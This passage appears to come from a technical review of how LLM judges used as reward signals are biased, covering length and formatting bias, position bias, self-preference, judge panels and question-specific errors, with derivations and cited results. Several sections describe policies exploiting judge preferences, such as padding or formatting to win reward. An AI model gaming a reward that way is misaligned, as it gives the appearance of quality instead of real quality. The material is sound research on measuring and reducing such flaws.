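Here $\theta$ is the ability of the model that wrote the answer, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question, $\alpha$ is the judge's severity, and $\tau_m$ is the difficulty of moving up from grade $m-1$ to grade $m$. To test for length bias, an auditor could add a term for length inside the brackets. Leniency would then appear as a low $\alpha$ rather than as a preference for long answers. The auditor would still need trusted grades, because without them the length term would absorb any real quality that comes with length.

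### When people like long answers too

Some developers want a judge to predict which answers users will choose. Users also like length and formatting, so a judge that shares this taste may be working as intended. Lukassen and colleagues cite research in which rich formatting swayed both people and judges, but also research in which judges favoured long answers more than people did. Part of a judge's preference may therefore be error even when the goal is to predict what users will choose.

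The choice of goal can change which judge looks better. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally correct answers 55% of the time, an old judge chooses it 65% of the time, and a new judge that penalizes padding chooses it 40% of the time. If the goal is correctness, the target is 50%, so the old judge is off by 15 points and the new one by 10. If the goal is human approval, the target is 55%, so the old judge is off by 10 points and the new one by 15.

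Collecting more human preference labels won't settle whether judges should reward correctness or clarity. If the goal is correctness, the length preference in those labels is a bias, and a judge that matches them perfectly will reproduce it. But a judge is right to mark down some padded answers if the goal is clarity. In the test by Lukassen and colleagues, the two answers differed mainly in clarity, so enough padding could make the better answer worse than the other.

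### What happens in training

The early evidence comes from learned reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models on three kinds of tasks and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer responses. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the measured improvement over the starting models. But they measured that improvement with a language model's simulated preferences, which may also favour longer responses.

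*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) extended this work to lists, links, bold text and emojis. Its experiments show that biased data making up less than 1% of the total can give a reward model a strong preference for a format. Training methods then easily exploit that preference, because changing a response's format is usually easier than improving its content.

Even a modest preference for one style can have a clear effect when a judge compares responses in pairs. Suppose a group contains eight equally good responses, four padded and four plain, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The judge picks the plain response in 60% of mixed pairs and chooses at random when both responses have the same style. Plain responses then win an average of 55.7% of their comparisons, and padded ones win 44.3%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives an average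 gap in advantage of about 0.6. This gap pushes the policy toward plain responses, and an equally strong preference for padding would push it just as hard toward padding.

By this reasoning, the 2026 judges in the padding test would discourage filler, at least until the policy found kinds of extra text that they reward. The policy in Wang and colleagues' work found the artificial style bonuses in the same way.

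A bias can shift a judge's numerical output while changing few of its verdicts. Padding the better answer changed about 9 in 100 verdicts by Jev, another typed decision model, but lowered the average probability Jev gave that answer by 16 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues warn that such shifts matter when developers use the probability as a reward, and group-relative training can magnify them.

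Responses can get longer during training because of the algorithm rather than the judge. The original GRPO averages the update over the words in each response, so each word of a long wrong answer is pushed down less than each word of a short one. This can make wrong answers longer even when every reward is correct. Dr. GRPO removes that averaging. To separate the two causes, researchers need a comparison run that uses the same algorithm with trusted rewards, and they need to track both length and trusted grades in both runs.

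### Remedies and their side effects

Every judge in the padding test was told to ignore length, but most still changed a substantial share of their verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that asking the same judge several times also adds little when its errors are correlated, because it tends to repeat the same mistake.

Developers can subtract a length penalty from the judge's reward, but a single penalty can't undo a bias that differs between right and wrong answers. The invented length-biased judge gives long answers a bonus of 0.30 when they are wrong and none when they are right. As a result, long answers score 0.125 above short ones on average, when they should score 0.05 below. A penalty of 0.175 on long answers restores the correct average gap. But long answers still score 0.125 more than short ones on a prompt where every answer is wrong, and 0.175 less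 where every answer is right, so the policy would learn to lengthen its wrong answers and shorten its right ones.

A rubric criterion for concision may work as a crude length penalty. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of responses, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A judge may therefore mark down a long answer that people wouldn't find wordy.

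Length-controlled scoring estimates what a judge would have preferred if the responses had been equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression to a judge's choices between each model and a baseline, with the difference in length as one of the predictors. It then sets that difference to zero and recalculates each model's win rate. This raised the rank correlation between the paper's leaderboard and one based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

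The method removes the whole statistical effect of length, including any real benefit of a fuller answer. It also corrects a model's average score on a leaderboard, whereas training requires a correction for each response. A correction fitted before training may become inaccurate once the policy starts writing kinds of long answers that were rare in the original data.

Style-matched comparisons remove the need to estimate the effect of length. In group-relative training, developers could compare each response only with others of similar length. Subtracting a separate mean reward for long and short responses removes the difference in their false-positive rates, so a response gains no advantage from its length alone. But this also removes any true difference in quality between long and short responses. If all four short responses in a group are right and all four long ones are wrong, every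 response would get an advantage of zero even if the judge made no errors, and the policy would learn nothing from that group.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) proposes limiting how much a measured bias can affect a judge's scores. In its tests, the adjusted rankings correlated 61% to 99% with the original ones. A high correlation shows that the method preserves the judge's rankings, but not that those rankings are right, because the original scores included the bias.

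Training the judge itself looks more effective, at least on tests for bias. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of a good and a bad response, added further bad responses that emphasized a feature such as length or formatting, and trained judges to prefer the good response. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the share of correct verdicts that a bias could overturn fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the extra responses lowered it only to 20.7%. On harder tests of judging, however, the extra responses reduced agreement with the correct labels, from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench and from 61.8% to 59.3% on RM-Bench.

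Some of the apparent gain may be a new bias in the opposite direction. After this training, the Qwen judge scored 77.4% on the biased pairs and 72.1% on the original ones. A Llama-based reward model trained on similar data scored 83.7% on the biased pairs and 77.2% on the originals. A judge that ignored length and formatting would have no obvious reason to do better when they favoured the wrong answer. But for most of the biases, both the training data and the test put the feature on the worse response, so a judge could do well by learning to penalize the feature. A policy trained on its rewards might then avoid lists and detailed explanations even where they help. Adding the same features to the better responses, as Lukassen and colleagues did with padding, would show whether the judge has learned to ignore them or to penalize them.

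## Position bias and self-preference in judges

A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. A judge may also favour text written by its own model or a related one. Unlike length and formatting, which vary between responses, these biases can give every response in a group the same bonus, and subtracting the group's mean reward then removes it. The harm therefore depends on how developers arrange the comparisons and on what differs between the responses.

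### How often order changes a verdict

The usual test for position bias is to show a judge the same pair twice, swapping the order the second time. Some verdicts would change even without the swap, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share that changes when they repeat the prompt. On 439 pairs, swapping the order changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for their two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for the five from 2026. The typed decision models were more sensitive than those five, with 8 for Jev and 24 for Tev1. The prompt for every judge included an instruction to ignore the order.

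Some other recent judges do much worse. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons of summaries. The judge chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models decided legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

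The order of the two texts matters most when they are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, using human ratings to measure the gap in each pair. The table shows four of the judges, and its two consistency columns are for readability.

| Judge | Same verdict after swap, closest quarter of pairs | Same verdict after swap, widest quarter | Reversals favouring the first text, readability | Reversals favouring the first text, essays |
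|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Two of these judges favoured the first text on one task and the second text on the other. A correction fitted on one kind of task could therefore worsen the bias on another.

Noise alone can't explain why a judge would reverse more than half its verdicts when the order of the two responses is swapped. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability $p$ in each order, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to diagnose four families of open models from 2024. Across the four, 55.4% of verdicts reversed, and for the Gemma 2 judge 78.8% did. If that judge responded only to position, it would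 have to pick the first response about 88% of the time to reverse that often.

Verdicts that reverse when the two responses are swapped carry little information about quality. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with reference labels. A judge's verdict in the original order matched the label for 60–69% of pairs when it was stable, but for only 47–51% when it reversed, which is about chance.

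### Random, fixed and correlated order

What position bias does to a reward depends on how the developers choose the order. The derivation here starts from the Bradley–Terry model that Brocai and Becker use, in which the chance of preferring one response grows with the gap in quality, and adds a bonus for the first position. Let $d$ be the quality of response A minus that of response B, and let $b$ be the bonus. Then

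$$P(\text{A wins}\mid\text{A first})=\sigma(d+b),\qquad P(\text{A wins}\mid\text{A second})=\sigma(d-b),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a gap into a probability.

If a coin toss decides the order, A wins with a probability halfway between these two. With a strong bonus of $b=2$, the better response wins 55% of the time instead of 62% in a close pair ($d=0.5$), and 94% instead of 98% in a wide pair ($d=4$). If we treat the better response as the good one, $J$ falls from 0.24 to 0.11 for the close pair and from 0.96 to 0.88 for the wide one. The bias weakens the signal but never favours the worse response on average. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on length or style, the error is also nondifferential between long and short responses, provided the quality gaps are similar for both.

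Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, since the two texts belong near each other anyway. This argument is weaker for training, because responses from one policy to one prompt are often close in quality and GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose a group has eight equally good responses, the judge always picks the first response in a pair, and each response's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Even if the developers balance the order as evenly as possible, four responses will come first four times and four will come first three times. Their rewards are 4/7 and 3/7, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. As with other random errors, the effect of the order averages out only over many groups.

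Many set-ups instead compare each of the policy's responses with one reference answer and always put the policy's response in the same position. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of leaderboards based on judge verdicts, warns that a position preference would not average out in this design and could shift win rates. In training, however, every response in the group gets the same bonus, which cancels exactly if the reward is the judge's underlying score.

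If the reward is a yes-or-no verdict, position bias can erase most of the reward differences between responses, even when it gives every response the same bonus. Suppose four responses match the reference ($d=0$) and four are better ($d=1$). Without position bias, they win 50% and 73% of the time. With a bonus of 3, they win 95% and 98% of the time, and all eight win in about 77% of groups. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the policy learns nothing from most prompts.

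The third case is the dangerous one, because a position bias turns into a bias for or against a feature if that feature affects the order. Imagine a training system that lists responses in the order in which they finish. Short responses finish sooner, so they might come first in 80% of the pairs that contain one short and one long response. If the judge picks the first response in 60% of evenly matched pairs, short responses will win

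$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$$

of those pairs. The judge ignores length, but its errors are differential between short and long responses. In a group of four equally good responses of each kind, this would create an average gap in advantage of about 0.36, compared with 0.6 for the judge described earlier that preferred plain responses 60% of the time. Shuffling the responses before judging would remove the gap at no cost.

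The order of responses can also be correlated with their quality. Lukassen and colleagues found that the benchmark their work builds on always shows the better response first. A judge biased toward the first position would look accurate on it, so they shuffled the order within pairs. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward model RRM-7B had an accuracy of 75.8% on a test of instruction following with one ordering of the pairs and 29.6% with another. Reversing every pair could cause such a gap only if the better response was in the same position in most pairs.

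### Judging both orders

Judging each pair in both orders removes the position bonus by design. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives the algebra for verdicts on a scale from −2 (the second response is much better) to +2 (the first is much better). If $q$ is the judge's preference for a response and $b$ is its preference for the first position, the verdict is $q+b$ when the response comes first and $-q+b$ when it comes second. Therefore

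$$q=\frac{v_{\text{first}}-v_{\text{second}}}{2},\qquad b=\frac{v_{\text{first}}+v_{\text{second}}}{2}.$$

For example, verdicts of +2 and 0 give a preference of 1 for the response and a position bias of 1. The calculation is less accurate near the ends of the scale. If the true $q$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, the first verdict should be +3, but the scale stops at +2, so the estimates become 1.5 and 0.5.

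Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, from 28 to 56 for a full set of comparisons among eight responses. In the example of eight equally good responses, it would remove the noise and give each a reward of exactly one half. Its effect on accuracy is usually smaller. For the typed decision models, averaging the probabilities from both orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. But it can make a very biased judge usable. Gemma-3-4B reversed most of its readability verdicts when the order was swapped, but with both orders counted, its ranking of the texts correlated with the human ranking at 0.68, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69.

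With yes-or-no verdicts, a pair counts as a tie if the verdict reverses when the answers are swapped, which also discards any real preference the judge had. Awuni and colleagues lost the signal from more than half of their pairs this way. If money is short, developers could judge the second order only where a reversal is likely. *Will the Judge Flip?* predicts reversals better from a judge's internal activations during a single reading than from the verdict and other outside information. A typed decision model's confidence also helps predict reversals. Across most of the bias tests by Lukassen and colleagues, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

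Training the judge can also reduce position bias, but a judge that is balanced on average may still favor one position in individual batches. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge trained by reinforcement learning at first favored the second response, then gradually approached an even split. The split still varied between batches until the researchers added a weighting against position bias.

### When a judge scores its own text highly

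Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than equally good answers from another model. If a judge gives its own answers an average score of 8 and another model's answers 7, some or all of the gap may be because its answers are better. Family preference is the same bias toward answers from related models, such as a larger or smaller model from the same developer. The studies differ mainly in how they control for quality.

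Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human grades. Nine models answered 596 prompts, the same nine models scored all the answers, and three trained people graded each answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. The study then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\text{score}=a_j+\beta_j\,q+\gamma_j\,\text{own}+\lambda_j\,\text{family}.$$

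Here $q$ is the human grade, $a_j$ is the general leniency of judge $j$, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human grades. The last two terms are the bonuses the judge gives to its own answers and to those of other models in its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a positive bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, but comparable to the gap of about 0.02 between the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

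As with length bias, noisy human grades can make real quality look like bias. Agreement between the human graders, corrected for chance, was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. But replacing the human grades with scores from models in other families gave similar results.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a judge's DBG score as the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get in a vote of three other language models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the vote gave them 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated itself. Comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested self-preference, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%.

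The DBG score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge whose own answers are weak will also get a high score if it can't tell good answers from bad. If its answers deserve to win 5% of comparisons and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 45 without favouring itself.

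### How much bias remains

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this kind of incompetence. They measure how often a judge prefers its own answer to a better reference answer, then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference. If the judge prefers the replacement just as often, its errors reflect poor judgment of the question rather than self-preference.

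On the instruction-following questions that Chen and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred its own worse answers with an average probability of 49.8%. Subtracting a baseline, its preference for other models' worse answers, left −0.2 points. Across 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

The remaining self-preference varied across models. For Qwen2.5-32B, self-preference on those questions fell from 22.3% to 11.9 points, and for Llama-3.3-70B on multiple-choice questions it fell from 65.4% to 23.3 points. The larger Qwen models kept more of their self-preference than the smaller ones, the opposite of the trend in the DBG scores. Roytburg and colleagues look only at a judge's own answers that should have lost. The DBG score also subtracts cases where a judge wrongly rejects its own better answer, so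 a judge that makes both mistakes equally often scores zero.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, find no self-preference when judges don't know whose work they are scoring. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, rather than writing text, and all ten then scored the selections. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. But the difference was 0.003 points on a 7-point scale after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

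Labeling a selection as the judge's "own" rather than another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. In a second test with full research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score.

Other studies find a bias that remains after their controls. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers from smaller models in the same families, for a total of 9,312 judgments. They show that the obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than the other families, mostly reflects the quality of that family's answers. Their corrected measure holds the answers fixed and compares how much support a family's answers get from the related judge with how much they get from the other three.

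| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The uncorrected measure shows strong bias in the Qwen judge and none in the Yi judge, but the corrected measure shows equal bias in both. Controlling for human verdicts did not reduce the effect.

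*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for three judges and found that the Gemma and Llama judges favoured models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, respectively, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on models from its own family.

The largest estimates come from Yang, Hu and colleagues' *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade answers to 100 questions on a 10-point scale, and treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer over an equally good one in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of the 20 judges, 17 had a significant bias. Eight favoured their own answers, by up to 31 percentage points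 (LongCat-Flash-Chat), and nine favoured other models' answers, by up to 23 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

These figures may still partly reflect differences in quality. The two graders' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66, so pairs they considered equal may not have been. If LongCat's answers are better than those grades suggest, every judge would choose them often, and comparing against the baseline wouldn't reveal this because the baseline excludes those answers. Comparing several judges on the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues do, would separate self-preference from differences in quality.

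The null result of Chae and colleagues may not apply to written answers, because their selections contain no wording, and wording may be what a judge favours. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the judge assigned about twice the probability to each word fragment of an answer from its own family as to one from another family. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Chen and colleagues also found that rewriting both models' answers in a common style lowered Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Chae and colleagues argue that each model's selections also follow a recognizable pattern, so judges should have favoured their own selections if familiarity were the cause. But a pattern in a list of 20 items may be much fainter than a writing style.

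Most of the self-preference in early studies came from poor controls. The remaining bias is often a few points, though it is larger for some judges and tasks and sometimes negative. That is enough to reorder close competitors on a leaderboard, but it doesn't establish how the bias affects training.

### What self-preference does in training

All the responses in a group normally come from the same policy. The following argument is a derivation from the advantage formula, not an experimental result. Suppose the judge adds a bonus $u$ to any response by a related model, and a further bonus that grows with how closely the response resembles the judge's own writing. If $q_i$ is the true quality of response $i$ and $m_i$ is its resemblance to the judge's writing,

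$$r_i=q_i+u+\lambda m_i,$$

and subtracting the group's mean leaves

$$r_i-\bar r=(q_i-\bar q)+\lambda\,(m_i-\bar m).$$

The family bonus $u$ disappears unless scores reach the top of the scale, so training a Qwen policy with a Qwen judge is less risky than a leaderboard result might suggest. Some responses still resemble the judge's own writing more than others, and this difference can steer a policy even if the policy comes from an unrelated model family.

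To see where this leads, suppose resemblance is the logarithm of the response's probability under the judge. By the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, the best policy among equally good responses is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p_{\text{judge}}(y)^{\lambda/\beta}.$$

Training pulls the policy toward text that the judge would have written. If the policy starts out using two phrasings equally often and the judge assigns one twice the probability of the other, the trained policy will use the more probable phrasing twice as often as the other when $\lambda=\beta$, and eight times as often when $\lambda=3\beta$.

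When the starting policy is also the judge, the formula becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\lambda/\beta}$, and the policy's most common outputs become even more common. With $\lambda=\beta$, a phrasing it uses 60% of the time rises to 69%. DeepSeek-V4's policy also judges its own answers, but the formula applies only loosely there because the judge changes during training.

Data from Awuni and colleagues give a rough estimate of this bias. In their model, an answer whose advantage in predictability is one standard deviation above average gains about 0.14 in log-odds, which would raise its chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 53.6%. Responses from one policy probably differ less in predictability than responses from four model families, so the effect on any single update would be small. But like other structured errors, it wouldn't average out in a larger batch.

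Family preference itself affects rewards again when a group contains responses from different models. For example, some developers might add a stronger model's answer to each group to help with prompts that the policy always fails. If the judge is related to that stronger model, only the added answer gets the bonus $u$. A judge prompt that labels some answers as the judge's own would have a similar effect. Family preference also matters when developers use one judge to choose between finished models from different families.

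None of these studies provides direct evidence by comparing a policy trained with a judge's self-preference to an otherwise identical one trained without it. The closest is *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), in which models improved through self-play against a judge that had no reference answers. The resulting errors were in the content of the answers rather than surface tricks, and prompting the judge to redo the calculation did not remove them. This shows a policy learning to produce answers the judge rates as plausible, but plausible text doesn't necessarily resemble the judge's own. For position bias, the *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* study randomizes the order of responses when collecting rewards and reports that its judge gives stable judgments when responses are reordered, but it doesn't isolate how much the randomization improves the policy.

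### Panels of judges

Developers can also average the verdicts of several judges from different model families, which dilutes any preference that only one judge has. If one judge on a four-judge panel is a Qwen model that favors Qwen answers by 7.6 points, and the other three have no such preference, the panel favors Qwen answers by 1.9 points. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share.

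Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much they share. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items each had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common label. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

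$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Even unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time, so agreement among the judges was a weak guarantee of correctness.

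Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, on which people disagree too. But the result was similar on RewardBench response pairs with definite right answers, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 independent ones. The panel was right on 92.7% of those pairs and its best member on 95.5%. Choosing the best member requires trusted labels, so a panel can still be sensible for developers who have none. Earlier research favouring panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat.

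Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike. Apart from one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Mixing different kinds of judge may not solve the problem either. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and the 2026 language-model judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups' prompt effects.

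A panel also can't cancel a position bias that its members share. On RewardBench, all nine of Kohli's judges leaned toward the first response despite an instruction not to. Having one judge evaluate each pair in both orders would address this bias and take fewer calls than adding eight judges.

The effective number of judges can overstate or understate what a panel adds to training. Kohli measured correlation across separate items, whereas a policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. If nine judges are all too harsh on one prompt, their shared error cancels when responses to that prompt are compared. A shared preference for one kind of wrong answer doesn't cancel, and averaging the judges' rewards doesn't reduce it. Subtracting each judge's mean error on each prompt before calculating the correlation would therefore better measure what the panel adds.

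## Judge errors concentrated on certain kinds of question

Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any penalty that a judge applies equally to every response to a prompt. But when verdicts are yes or no, a harsh judge rejects some right answers, which shrinks the average difference in reward between right and wrong ones. If this happens mainly on one kind of question, such as history questions or questions in Japanese, the policy learns that kind more slowly. If the policy is allowed to say "I don't know", it can learn to stop answering those questions.

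### A separate J for each kind of question

Suppose a judge's error rates depend only on the kind of question, $k$, and whether the answer is right. Within each kind, these errors are random, so they favour no style of answer and only scale the signal by that kind's Youden index, $J_k$. For example, a judge might reject every wrong answer but accept 90% of right answers in geography and only 30% in history. If half the policy's answers are right in both subjects, the earlier $J/\sigma$ formula gives a gap between right and wrong answers of 1.8 in geography and 0.8 in history.

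A judge often repeats its verdict when the same answer comes up again. A sensitivity of 30% may therefore mean that it always accepts the right answer to three in ten history questions and always rejects it for the rest. Plesner and colleagues analyse groups in which the judge makes one decision for all the right answers and a separate one for all the wrong answers. With a false-negative rate of $a$ and a false-positive rate of $b$, the group's advantages stay correct with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, reverse with probability $ab$, and become zero otherwise. For $a=0.7$ and $b=0.1$, these probabilities are 27%, 7% and 66%.

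Errors cluster by question in practice. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) ran rule-based checkers on 24,998 groups of eight maths answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, eight such verdicts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with written units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin warns that some of the correlation may reflect how hard each question is.

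A judge's error rate can depend on how difficult the question is. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The reward signal was therefore weakest on the problems from which a policy usually has the most to learn.

### When the policy can decline to answer

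Now suppose that "I don't know" always earns 0.5, while an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Six of eight responses to a question about the Roman Empire's capital say "Rome" and two say "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", each "Rome" response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each "I don't know" gets −1.73. If the judge rejects "Rome", the signs reverse, and each "I don't know" gets +1.73. If all eight responses had said "Rome", wrongly rejecting it would have had no effect.

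If the policy's answer to a question is right with probability $p$, answering earns more than abstaining only when

$$f_k+J_k\,p>0.5,$$

where $f_k$ is the false-positive rate. This rate cancels when the policy chooses between two answers, but it matters here because the judge's errors affect answers and not abstentions. For a policy that is always right, the condition is simply that the judge's sensitivity exceeds one half. A judge that accepts 40% of right history answers would reward a perfect historian for giving up history.

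### The capitals of former states

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this choice in 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with the rewards described above. Each run used GRPO with groups of eight, a KL penalty and 750 training questions from one of three trivia collections. Yue and Vance then tested each trained model on about 750 other questions.

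Yue and Vance mainly used open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters as judges, without showing them reference answers. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and the answer was accepted if that probability met a threshold the researchers had chosen. At a threshold of 0.5, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter thresholds, at which a judge accepted as many answers as an answer key did, or only 50% or 35% of them.

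A strict enough judge has to reject some right answers, however well it can tell them from wrong ones. On the questions from PopQA, one of the three collections, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepts only 35% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the right ones. The judge's scores determine which right answers it rejects. At its strictest threshold, 0.98, the Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being right.

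Seventeen of the 750 training questions were about the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers at its strictest setting. Yue and Vance then tested Llama on 187 other former-state capitals that it had named correctly before training. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, but for only about 1% of the present-day capitals it had previously named correctly.

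| Llama's grader | Former-state answers rejected in training (of 12) | New questions Llama declined | Known former-state capitals declined | Same, with random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen judge, threshold of 0.5 | 2 | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the key | 6 | 26% | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 8 | 48% | 88% | 33% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 11 | 61% | 98% | 54% |

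The last column is a control whose grader used the answer key but rejected right answers at random. The comparison uses the runs in which Llama abstained about as often as it did under the judge. Of the former-state capitals it had known, Llama lost 42% under the Qwen judge and 38% under a Mistral judge, both with thresholds as lenient as the key, compared with 4–5% under the matched random rejections.

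At that threshold the result is unstable. Individual runs lost 10–68% with the Qwen judge and 24–67% with the Mistral judge, while the average loss was only 3% with the Gemma judge and 7% with the OLMo judge. At the strictest threshold, Llama lost 89–98% of these capitals across the four judges, and the Qwen policy lost 53–82%.

The random control also differs from a judge in that it draws a new verdict for every response. Yue and Vance therefore tried fixed rejections as well, rejecting as many right answers as the Mistral judge did but on arbitrarily chosen questions. Llama then declined to answer 95% of questions about the capitals of former states and 60% of those about the capitals of present-day states. Fixed rejections can evidently make Llama stop answering questions about capitals in general, but the judge's own pattern of rejections separated former states from present-day ones.

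### Changing twelve verdicts

To test whether the twelve training answers caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied the Mistral judge's rejections at its strictest threshold into a fixed grader. They then changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each policy declined afterwards, averaged over two runs.

| Rejected, of the twelve | Llama | Qwen |
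|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The two Llama runs with no rejections among the twelve lost 9% and 54%, so rejections outside the twelve also did some harm. A cleaner test used a grader that copied the Qwen judge at the threshold matching the answer key's leniency. Llama declined to answer 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. Each condition had three runs, and the ranges for the two conditions did not overlap.

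Twelve of the 750 questions could have such an effect because they supplied roughly 490 graded responses. Each question came up about five times during training, with eight responses each time.

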